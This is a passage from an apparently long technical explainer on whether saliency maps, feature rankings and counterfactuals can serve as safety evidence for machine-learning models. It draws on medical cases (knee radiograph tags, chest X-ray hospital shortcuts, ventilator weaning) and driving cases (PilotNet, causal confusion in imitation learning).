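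False alarms are a more basic problem. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, so it predicted nothing, and in the last it never appeared. The networks from the first condition did use the watermark: their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it became equally common on cats and dogs. Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps with five methods and measured:

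relative importance = average attribution in the watermark area ÷ average attribution in the whole image

This was about 2 for images with a watermark and about 1 for images without one, under all three training conditions. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. The watermark's role in training, whether it had predicted the class or had been equally common in both classes, explained only 2% or 3%. A simple edge filter, which uses no network, produced similar maps.

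The difference between the networks was small but consistent. It might be larger in a network that relied almost entirely on the watermark, because these networks still had an AUC of 0.86 without it. Even so, the result agrees with the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found. It also means SpRAy might group maps that highlight a tag even if the classifier ignores the tag. The horse tag is still a convincing discovery because Lapuschkin and colleagues cut it out and pasted it elsewhere.

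The experiment also raises doubt about the accuracy that Cardozo and colleagues reported. They trained their sound networks on clean images, so the second classifier may partly have recognised networks that had never seen the signal. In the watermark experiment, with integrated gradients, whether a network had seen the watermark explained 7% of the variation, while what the watermark predicted explained 2%.

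### Finding suspects without a heatmap

Explanations can suggest possible shortcuts, but a developer can also test for a shortcut without naming it first, by hiding everything the model is supposed to use and checking whether it still performs well. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, cites earlier work in which some COVID-19 classifiers performed just as well with the lungs covered in the images, and a dementia study that reached nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of recordings.

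For the knee classifier, the developer would cover the joint in every withheld radiograph. The classifier that reads only the tag would still be right 85% of the time at the two invented hospitals. The test could also detect reliance on an unusual contrast setting, because that affects the rest of the image too. It would miss a shortcut that exists only inside the covered area, and it can give a false alarm because the surrounding bone may contain real signs of disease.

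A suspect can then go through a cheap screen on existing data. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, examines cases in which the suspected cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. For the tag, these are healthy patients whose radiographs have one. If the classifier reports arthritis in 60 of 200 healthy patients with a tag and 90 of 900 without one, the rates are 30% and 10%. A two-proportion test gives:

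z = (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ √[0.136 × 0.864 × (1/200 + 1/900)] ≈ 7.5

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. But healthy patients at an orthopaedic hospital may have other knee problems that cause the classifier to make mistakes, so the tag is still only a suspected cause.

### Confirming the suspect

The intervention test shows whether the tag itself changes the output. The developer adds the tag to untagged radiographs that the classifier called healthy and calculates the spurious score. For comparison, she repeats the test with a meaningless mark of the same size. If the tag changes 44 of 200 results and the meaningless mark changes 2, the scores are 0.22 and 0.01, and she has confirmed the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues would have called this network neither faulty nor sound, but it clearly does not meet a safety claim that allows fewer than 1% of results to change.

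She should also remove the tag from radiographs that the classifier called arthritic, since the spurious score measures changes in only one direction. She should test a blur or contrast setting the same way, changing it over the whole image at several strengths.

Software called a counterfactual explainer can suggest and test an edit at the same time, by searching for a small, realistic change that reverses the classifier's answer. Delzer and Bender show a face that a network reclassified as smiling after the explainer made a watermark bolder and left the mouth unchanged. A person still has to recognise that the watermark is irrelevant. The search also has to stay close to realistic images, because otherwise it may find a faint noise pattern that reverses the answer without revealing any feature a person could name.

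### Correcting the data or the model

The most direct correction is to remove the shortcut from the data and retrain. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) argues that cleaning the dataset stops the same shortcut from returning whenever someone trains or updates a model. But the cleaning must not create a new clue. If the developer puts a black rectangle over each tag and leaves untagged images alone, the network can learn to rely on the rectangle instead. She has to cover the same area in every image, both in training and in service.

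When she can't cut out the shortcut, she can balance the data instead, as Zech and colleagues did when they made pneumonia equally common at both hospitals. This is difficult if exceptions to the shortcut are rare. Deep feature reweighting, for example, retrains only the network's last layer, on a set with equal numbers of images from every combination of class and shortcut. If there are four combinations and the smallest has 8 images, the whole set has only 32.

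Another approach leaves the images alone and penalises the network for using a region that someone has marked as irrelevant:

loss = classification error + λ × attribution inside the marked region

"Right for the Right Reasons" trains a model with a penalty on attribution to a shortcut that someone has already found and outlined. It therefore cannot correct for a blur or contrast setting that covers the whole image. The penalty may also reduce the attribution without reducing the model's reliance on the shortcut. For example, a penalty on the gradient would miss the supplier's altered function in the previous section, whose output still depends on the tag. Clean heatmaps after this kind of training are therefore not evidence that the correction worked.

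A related method, RR-ClArC, penalises the network's sensitivity to a concept vector for the shortcut. The penalty is the square of the sensitivity S that TCAV uses. The method fails if the vector is wrong. For example, suppose the true direction of the tag is (0, 1) but the developer's vector is (0.6, 0.8). A network with the gradient (0.8, −0.6) has a penalty of (0.48 − 0.48)² = 0, even though the tag still lowers its arthritis score. P-ClArC removes the vector's direction from the activations. If that direction overlaps with joint-space narrowing, P-ClArC also removes part of the evidence for arthritis.

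Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on the same faulty networks. The methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) was the most consistent. CFKD generates counterfactual images and asks an expert whether the true class has changed. If only the shortcut has changed, CFKD adds the image to the training set with its original label. An image of a healthy knee with an added tag would keep the label "healthy", which supplies the kind of example the data lacked. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

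### Testing the corrected classifier

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a correction worked, because most of the test images still follow the shortcut. The developer should calculate accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut. For the original tag-reading classifier, the figures are:

| Patients | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arthritis, tag | 800 | 100% |
| Healthy, tag | 200 | 0% |
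| Arthritis, no tag | 100 | 0% |
| Healthy, no tag | 900 | 100% |

Overall accuracy is 85%, but the average across the four groups is 50%, and two of them score 0%. A successful correction should raise those two without much loss in the others. Measuring this requires enough images in each group. In most of the datasets that Delzer and Bender used, the smallest group had two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They found that such small groups made choosing between corrected models unreliable.

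The developer then repeats the intervention test on held-out radiographs. She also has to repeat the search, because a network that can no longer use the tag may rely on the scanner's contrast setting instead.

If the new search finds nothing, its value depends on how often the team finds shortcuts that are really there. The developer can measure this by having a colleague plant shortcuts in some trial networks and giving those to the team, mixed with sound ones, without saying which are which. Suppose the team never accuses a sound network, and half of all networks like this one have a hidden shortcut. If the team finds 3 in 10 planted shortcuts, the chance that a network has one after a clean search is:

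(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 41%

If it finds 9 in 10, the chance falls to 9%. Both figures assume that real shortcuts are as easy to find as the planted ones, so the colleague should plant blurs and contrast changes as well as tags.

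## Medical cases: ventilator weaning and radiology

Assessors can use published cases to see how well explanation evidence works on real patients' data. Jia and colleagues built a GSN argument for a model that predicts when an intensive-care patient can come off a ventilator. In radiology, researchers have investigated why chest X-ray classifiers failed at new hospitals and compared heatmaps with radiologists' drawings.

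### The weaning model and its argument

Patients who cannot breathe unaided may need a tube in the windpipe, connected to a ventilator. Removing the tube is called extubation. If doctors do this too early, they may have to put the tube back urgently, and if they wait too long, the patient suffers more discomfort and remains at risk of complications such as pneumonia. The argument's safety requirement is "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely".

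Jia and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, to train a convolutional network that predicts whether a patient will be ready in the next hour. Its 25 inputs include age, heart rate, ventilator settings and the result of any trial of spontaneous breathing. The argument divides by stage of development. Of the four goals below, the first rests on measured performance and the other three on explanations:

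| Goal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The choice of algorithm considers the trade-off between performance and explainability | AUC of six kinds of model |
| The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement | Influential training cases |
| Valid clinical association | Feature ranking from DeepLIFT |
| Robustness | Counterfactual examples for one patient |

They left the goals on data quality and on the correctness of the software undeveloped. For the choice of algorithm, they compared these models on the same data:

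| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.748 |

Given one patient who is ready and one who is not, the convolutional network ranks them correctly about 92% of the time and logistic regression about 83%. Rudin wants developers to report this kind of comparison. The large gap may overstate how much performance is lost by using a readable model, though. The random forest did worse than a single decision tree, which is odd because a forest combines many trees and usually does better, so the alternatives to the network may have needed more tuning. The comparison also omits generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input and which Jia and colleagues list as interpretable.

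AUC doesn't measure timeliness either. A model could rank patients well but, at the hospital's threshold, still classify many of them as ready hours too soon. To support the requirement, the developer would need to report how often the model's predictions are early or late, and by how much.

### Influential training cases

The team was unsure whether to train the network on patients whose extubation had failed, meaning they needed the tube again within 48 hours. Doctors may have removed these patients' tubes too early, so training on their records could lead the network to predict that other patients are ready before they are.

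The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without. Overall accuracy hardly differed. From the test patients on whom the two networks disagreed, they picked one at random. This patient needed to stay on the ventilator, and only the network trained without the failed cases predicted that. They then estimated how much each training case z had helped or harmed the other prediction:

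influence of z = ∇L(test case)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the training loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. A positive value means that giving training case z slightly more weight would reduce the error on the test case. Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were failed extubations. More of the most influential failed extubations were harmful than helpful, and the team excluded all such patients from training.

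The suspicion was reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from one patient, chosen because the networks disagreed about the case. The figure of three in 15 is also hard to interpret without a base rate. If a fifth of the training cases were failed extubations, a random draw of 15 would contain three on average. A better test would count both networks' premature predictions on a large set of patients withheld from training. Patients whose extubations fail will still be on the ward even if such cases are left out of the training data, so the developer should also report the chosen network's errors on them separately.

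### A ranking that clinicians agree with

Jia and colleagues averaged the network's DeepLIFT scores over the whole dataset to show that it relies on clinically relevant inputs. The five highest-ranked inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the fraction of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator mode, and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. The ranking was consistent with the views of the clinicians they consulted and with a published weaning checklist, which includes, for example, whether the patient is cooperative and free of pain.

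They preferred a ranking to a set of extracted rules because the task has no settled rules, and clinicians can more easily agree on which factors matter. This makes a ranking easier to review but doesn't make it more likely to describe the network accurately.

In the argument, the goal of valid clinical association has two subgoals. The first is that the choice of method is reasonable, and the stated reason is that DeepLIFT handles the flat regions and sudden jumps that mislead a plain gradient. The second is that clinical evidence supports the ranking. No goal requires measuring whether the ranking is faithful to this network. Clinicians would approve a list headed by sedation and oxygen whatever model produced it, so their agreement shows only that the ranking is plausible.

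The low rank of gender is weak evidence that the network ignores it, partly because DeepLIFT compares each patient's data with a reference. In that reference, Jia and colleagues set every input to its lowest value in the dataset. If the data record women as 0 and men as 1, a woman's value equals the reference, so DeepLIFT gives gender a score of zero for every woman, however the network uses it. For men, gender might raise the output by 0.1 in half the cases and lower it by 0.1 in the rest, and the signed scores would again average zero.

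A direct test is easy to run on tabular data. The developer changes the gender in every withheld record, leaves the other inputs alone and counts how many predictions change. To test the whole ranking, she could swap the values of one input at a time between patients and measure the fall in AUC. If the ranking is faithful, the fall should be larger for the top five inputs than for the bottom five. Some swaps would produce records of impossible patients, so she should check the result with smaller, realistic changes. The argument could then include a further goal, "The ranking is faithful to the weaning network", with these results as its solution.

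### Five changes that were enough

Jia and colleagues generated three counterfactual examples, which are altered inputs that reverse the prediction, for a 78-year-old woman on a ventilator. The network's output for her was 0.93, and any output above 0.5 is a prediction that ventilation should continue.

| Example | Changes | Number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Airway pressure between breaths from 10 to 5, breathing trial completed, new ventilator mode, breathing rate from 24 to 26, arterial oxygen pressure from 124 to 108 | 5 | 0.44 |
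| 2 | The same pressure change, breathing trial completed, new ventilator mode, and six others | 9 | 0.17 |
| 3 | The same pressure change, breathing trial completed, new ventilator mode, oxygen saturation from 98 to 96, breath volume from 541 to 560 | 5 | 0.36 |

They conclude that at least five inputs have to change to reverse the prediction, and that the network is therefore robust for this patient. The table shows only that five changes are enough. The search that produced the examples also aimed to make them realistic and varied, and nobody showed that it had found the example with the fewest changes.

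There is good reason to suspect that fewer changes would reverse the prediction, because all three examples share three of them: a completed breathing trial, a new ventilator mode and the same drop in pressure. Those three might be enough together, or the breathing trial might be enough alone. The developer could find out by running the network on the 30 smaller combinations of the five changes in the first example. This would not test changes to other inputs or to other values. To prove that changing four or fewer inputs is never enough, she would have to consider up to 15,275 sets of inputs, with every realistic value of each input.

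The number of changed inputs is also a questionable measure of robustness. Jia and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that the straight-line distance between the original and the counterfactual may be the best measure. Five tiny changes could produce a much shorter distance than one large change. It is also not always a fault if a small change alters the prediction. A successful breathing trial is strong evidence that a patient can breathe unaided, so a doctor might want it to change the prediction.

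The researchers acknowledge that one patient cannot show that the model is robust, and they mark the goal as needing further development. They suggest that a clinician might one day use counterfactuals to plan how to prepare a patient for extubation. The clinician would need to know that the counterfactuals describe the network rather than the patient's lungs. Turning the pressure down to 5 changes an input to the network but may not make the patient any readier to breathe alone.

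### Explanations across the life cycle

Jia and colleagues generalise from the case to a table of which explanations to use at each stage:

| Stage | Activity | Explanations | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Data management | Prototypes, which are typical examples from the data | Developers, regulators, hospital managers |
| Development | Choice of algorithm | Trade-off between performance and explainability | Developers |
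| Development | Training | Adversarial examples, influential training cases | Developers |
| Development | Verification and validation | Global feature importance, counterfactuals | Developers, regulators, hospital managers, insurers |
| Operation | Decision support | Local feature importance, counterfactuals | Clinicians, patients |

The developer has to produce the explanations again whenever the model changes. For images, Jia and colleagues find concept analysis, with concepts that clinicians define in advance, more appealing than saliency maps.

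They acknowledge that no hospital had used the model, that the evidence was not enough to justify deployment, and that clinical trials would often be necessary. They also note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanation methods. For instance, the plain gradient passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues but did not stand out in another group's evaluation. This is a good reason to test DeepLIFT on the weaning network itself.

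### Pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital

The pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues scored well on pooled radiographs from Mount Sinai and the NIH partly because they could distinguish the two hospitals' images. As a result, the network trained on both hospitals raised more false alarms when tested on images from Indiana or the NIH alone. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set, it flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled images, compared with 77% at both Indiana and the NIH, even though the NIH had supplied some of its training data.

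The researchers divided each radiograph into 49 regions to see which ones their separate hospital-naming network could use to identify the hospital. In 100 NIH images, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed most, and heatmaps of individual images highlighted the metal token that technicians place there to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because most of the remaining image also helped identify the hospital.

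These heatmaps explain the network that named hospitals, so they establish only that the clue was available to a pneumonia network. The evidence that pneumonia networks used it comes from the experiment in which the researchers varied how common pneumonia was at each hospital. They drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at those hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
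|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored at the training hospitals. Even with so few pneumonia cases in Indiana, the network scored significantly lower there than at the training hospitals for all four unbalanced sets.

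Testing at a single hospital would not have avoided the problem. A network could tell whether a portable scan at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

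### COVID-19 networks and the edited radiographs

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned. Many of the groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly.

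The first dataset was built the same way, combining 408 positive radiographs from journal figures and websites with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The second seemed safer because its positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain. The networks did well on held-back images from their own dataset. But those trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second, and those trained on the second also did badly on the first.

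DeGrave and colleagues checked several other possible causes of the fall in performance. Performance also fell for simpler models, and for the original networks when the researchers counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) likewise reported high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

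The researchers then used saliency maps to look for features the networks might be using. They made the maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case the negative training images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image edges and the outline of the heart. To find other possible features, the researchers trained generative networks to make negative radiographs look positive and vice versa. These networks altered the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they often added or removed markers and changed the image borders too.

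The researchers tested the suspects by editing radiographs. In one pair, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image and measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of the odds that the network gives for COVID-19. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size:

p = (random swaps with a larger effect + 1) ÷ (random swaps + 1)

| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds | p |
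|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0.001 |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about a million | 0.005 |
| Negative image has its shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 | 0.005 |

This is much stronger evidence than the maps because it shows that a medically irrelevant mark changed the output. A count of how many images in a large sample changed class would make it even stronger.

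Testing on outside data exposed this fault, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it can miss others. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays passed from front to back, about as well at a new hospital as at the old one. If either is related to COVID-19 at both hospitals, the score of a network that relies on it will not drop. Patient positioning was a shortcut of this kind in their own two datasets. They infer that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, but they did not measure how much of the half that remained on outside data came from such shortcuts.

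A later benchmark, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), includes a related check. It tests British-trained models on images from an independent hospital in Leeds and on Spanish images, and it also relabels some Leeds patients so that other kinds of pneumonia count as positive. A model that does better under the new labels may be detecting pneumonia in general.

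### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

Several teams have asked whether heatmaps highlight the abnormality that a radiologist would outline. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on networks for pneumothorax and pneumonia. Their measure of overlap combines two quantities:

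precision = highlighted pixels inside the outline ÷ all highlighted pixels

recall = highlighted pixels inside the outline ÷ all pixels inside the outline

Both depend on how high a pixel's score must be to count as highlighted. Varying this cutoff traces a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect map. For comparison, the researchers also scored a network trained on outlines to find the abnormality, and a single "average mask" made by averaging the outlines in the training and validation images.

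| What they scored | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on outlines | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average mask is a more revealing comparison than the network trained on outlines, which had an unfair advantage. The mask is the same for every patient and uses no classifier, yet only XRAI, which scores whole regions, significantly beat it. The network's results still support the practical advice of Arun and colleagues that anyone who wants to locate an abnormality should train a model for that task.

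They also randomised the network's weights to test whether each method's explanations depended on what the network had learned. XRAI, the method with the best overlap, failed this test on both datasets. It was also the most repeatable when they trained the same kind of network twice. Perhaps its regions follow visible boundaries in the radiograph, which don't change with the weights.

Guided backpropagation passed Arun and colleagues' sanity check but had failed Adebayo and colleagues' version, while the plain gradient had passed the earlier version but failed Arun and colleagues' check on pneumothorax. The pass mark may explain the difference. To pass Arun and colleagues' check, a map had to change enough to resemble the original less than two different patients' maps resemble each other on average. That standard is easy to meet if a method produces similar maps for every patient. An assessor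 who reads that a method "passed the sanity check" therefore needs to know the similarity measure and the pass mark.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, added a human benchmark. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings. This allowed the researchers to compare the heatmaps with the level of agreement that experts reach among themselves. Of seven saliency methods, Grad-CAM generally did best, and its results against the human benchmark were:

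| | Intersection over union | Hit rate (highest point inside the outline) |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall | 26.6% | 29.4% |
| Shortfall for lung lesions, the largest | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| Findings on which radiologists were significantly better | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 of 10 | None |

The shortfall was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. The map could be poor even when the classifier performed well. For support devices such as tubes and wires, the classifier's AUC was 0.969, but the highest point of the map was on the device only 36% of the time.

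Two features of the study's design limit its use in a safety argument. Saporta and colleagues scored only images in which the classifier had correctly found the abnormality, so the results don't cover missed cases, where an explanation may matter most. Their main results also come from an ensemble of 30 networks. The best single network had lower overlap for every finding, so a hospital that runs one network can't rely on the ensemble's figures.

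### What poor overlap can mean

When a map misses the outline, the fault may lie with the map or with the classifier, and Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know which. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube in a patient with a pneumothorax. If a classifier recognises the tube, a faithful map will highlight it, but the overlap score would count this accurate warning as an error because most of the tube may lie outside the outline.

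The developer can separate the two explanations by editing the image. Suppose a map for a patient with a pneumothorax highlights only the tube. She erases the tube from one copy and the trapped air from another, using realistic edits:

| Output without the tube | Output without the air | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | The map is right, and the classifier relies on a shortcut |
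| Unchanged | Falls | The map is wrong about this image |
| Falls | Falls | The map is incomplete |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Either feature may be enough alone, or the classifier uses something else, so she should erase both |

Only the second and third results count against the saliency method. Published overlap scores rarely come with such edits, so they are better evidence of whether a map can locate disease than of whether it is faithful to the model.

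### Imaging results from 2025 and 2026

In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from three sets of 3D scans without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The study used only one reader and was promoting a rival design, but zero out of 150 is hard to interpret favorably, and a doctor could not have used those maps to find the lesions.

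*Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* (2026) compares relevance maps with hand-drawn outlines of the lungs and checks for attribution at the image borders. The border check is sensible given the COVID-19 cases. A map that stays inside the lungs is less informative, because the lungs fill much of a chest radiograph and a scanner's contrast setting also affects how they appear.

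*MedicalPatchNet* (2026) instead proposes a chest X-ray classifier that is meant to show how much each patch of the image contributed to its output. Its developers trained it on 223,414 radiographs and used the outlines from Saporta and colleagues to compare its maps with those of Grad-CAM and two related methods. If the patch scores add up to the output, the map can't be wrong about how much each patch contributed. Poor overlap with an outline is then easier to interpret, because it means that either the classifier is at fault or the outline omits something relevant.

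Poolpol and colleagues (2026) measured faithfulness directly in a breast MRI study, but their results depended heavily on how they removed parts of the scan.

### Validation or explanation

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam published a well-known objection to this whole line of work, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue for validating medical models rigorously rather than relying on explanations. According to Jia and colleagues, the paper's reasoning is that explanation methods only describe what a model does and cannot establish whether that behaviour is right.

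Studies of clinicians give the critics some support. Arun and colleagues cite a study of diabetic eye disease in which showing clinicians heatmaps along with the model's prediction did not improve their readings more than showing the prediction alone. They cite another in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly, despite its poor results in technical tests.

Jia and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of York, accept the objection. They reply that clinicians supply that judgement and nobody should expect an explanation to do so. The explanation gives clinicians something to judge, so it "serves as the unacknowledged bridge" between the model and their evaluation. In the weaning case, the network ranks its inputs, and the clinicians decide whether a sound model should rank them that way.

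The reply is convincing only if the ranking is faithful. If the network relies heavily on gender, the clinicians have judged an inaccurate description of it. The weaning argument has no goal that would reveal this error, so the example doesn't yet meet the reply's condition.

Validation can also fail to reveal a shortcut if the test set shares it with the training data. Zech and colleagues point out that a pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest tubes might generalise well to other hospitals, where doctors use the same treatment, and still miss patients who arrive in an emergency department without a tube. Suppose it detects 95% of cases with a tube and 40% of those without. It would detect 89.5% of cases in an outside test set where 90% of pneumothorax patients have a tube, but only 40% in an emergency department where none do.

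Reporting results separately for patients with and without a tube would reveal the fault without any heatmap, but someone first has to think of dividing the patients this way. A heatmap or a radiologist looking through the images can prompt that idea. The separate results are much stronger evidence in the safety argument than the heatmap, because they show how many untreated patients the classifier would miss.

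## Driving cases: steering networks and pedestrian detection

Unlike a chest X-ray classifier, a driving network affects its next input image, because its output moves the car. Explanations used as evidence in a driving safety argument therefore have to cover a whole manoeuvre as well as single images.

### Shifting what PilotNet highlights

PilotNet is an NVIDIA network that steers a car using images from a front-facing camera. Its training data paired road images with a human driver's steering. The network outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so 0 means straight ahead.

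Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, wanted to know which parts of the image influence the steering. They computed a saliency map from the activations of the five convolutional layers:

1. Average the feature maps of each layer into one grid.
2. Enlarge the top layer's grid to the size of the grid below it, and multiply the two grids location by location.
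3. Repeat this down to the input image, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

A region scores highly only if it is active in every layer. Suppose a lane marking has average activations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 in three layers, and a line from a pedestrian crossing has 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying each set gives scores, before rescaling, of 0.36 for the lane marking and 0.054 for the crossing line.

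The maps looked sensible. They highlighted lane markings and the bases of cars but not a crossing line. Where the road had no markings, they highlighted parked cars or the grass at the edge. One map highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the researchers believed the training data contained no such vehicle.

But the calculation uses neither the steering command nor the three fully connected layers that produce it. The lane marking would still score 0.36 if those layers ignored it. The map therefore shows which regions are active in the network, but a safety argument needs further evidence that those regions affect the steering.

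Bojarski and colleagues tested this by moving parts of the image sideways. They took the pixels above a threshold on the map, added a margin of 30 pixels around them, and treated everything else as background. They then measured the median change in the steering output over 200 images:

| Pixels shifted | Expected change in steering | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Salient regions only | Significant | Linear, and "nearly as large" as for the whole image |
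| Background only | Minimal | Much smaller than for the salient regions |
| Whole image | Used for comparison | Slightly larger than for the salient regions |

This is much stronger evidence than the maps, because it measures the network's output and either prediction could have failed. The whole-image shift also gives a scale for the result by showing how much the steering can respond to a shift of that size.

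The test's 30-pixel margin turns a line 4 pixels wide into a band 64 pixels wide, and Bojarski and colleagues do not report how much of the image the salient regions covered. If the regions covered most of it, almost any choice of regions would have passed, so a developer should also shift randomly chosen regions of the same total size. The median can hide exceptions, so the developer should also report the worst images and separate results for unmarked roads, rain and low sun.

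The test also moves all the salient regions together, so it doesn't show which of them matter. The researchers conclude that PilotNet has learned to recognise bushes along the road and unusual vehicles, but the shift test can't separate the effect of the bushes from that of the lane markings. To support the claim about bushes, the developer would have to shift or remove the bushes alone.

The PilotNet team did not present the network as a complete safety solution. In 2017 they wrote that it needed major improvements before it could drive without human intervention. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later version that produced a whole trajectory instead of a steering angle, and the team expected it to improve safety when combined with diverse and redundant systems.

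### A brake light that predicts braking

A network that learns by copying a human driver can mistake an effect of the driver's action for its cause, a kind of shortcut that medical classifiers don't have. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) call this causal misidentification in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, and illustrate it with two imaginary networks. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. The other sees the same image with the dashboard masked, and it learns to brake for pedestrians.

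A hypothetical example shows why ordinary testing would miss the fault. Suppose a camera records a driver for 50 minutes at 10 images a second, giving 30,000 images, and the driver brakes 100 times for three seconds each. The light comes on one image after the driver starts braking and goes off one image after they stop. The rule "brake when the light is on" is therefore wrong on two images each time the driver brakes, or 200 in total, and matches the driver's braking on 99.3% of the images. On the road, a network following this rule would never brake, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

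de Haan and colleagues did not test a real dashboard. They added the previous action to the input in simple control tasks and video games, for example as a digit in the corner of the screen. All the networks copied held-out demonstrations almost perfectly, but those with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well or never managed it. In the game Pong, the network with the digit had a lower error on held-out demonstrations and a lower score when it played.

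For driving, they reproduce results that Dequan Wang and others obtained in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two networks with the same architecture learned to drive from overhead images, and one of them also received the car's past positions:

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
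| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network that was also given past positions predicted the demonstrations better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal misidentification in realistic driving. The result fits their explanation, but the collision figures vary widely, and the table doesn't show that the network was copying its own earlier actions. The past positions could have harmed its driving in some other way.

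### Whether a heatmap would have shown it

A faithful heatmap could reveal the network's reliance on the dashboard light, provided that someone looked at the right images. While the car is braking, the light is on and the map should highlight it, which a reviewer would probably find odd. In the dangerous case, a pedestrian has stepped out but the light is still off, and the network outputs "don't brake". A map of that image made with integrated gradients and a black baseline could give the dark light a score of zero, so a reviewer who studied only the failures could miss the cause.

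*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) examines networks that receive several past observations and learn to repeat the previous action. If those observations are camera images, the network can infer that action from how the whole scene moved between them. A heatmap might then highlight the road and the car ahead, as a reviewer would hope, even though the network is using them only to infer its previous action.

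The comparison in the table suggests a better way to search for problems. The developer trains one network with the suspect input and one without it, then has both drive in a simulator. If the network without that input drives better, she has found a problem that neither the held-out error nor a plausible map would have revealed.

De Haan and colleagues automated a search of this kind. They trained a single network to act with any selection of its inputs:

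action = f(X ⊙ G, G)

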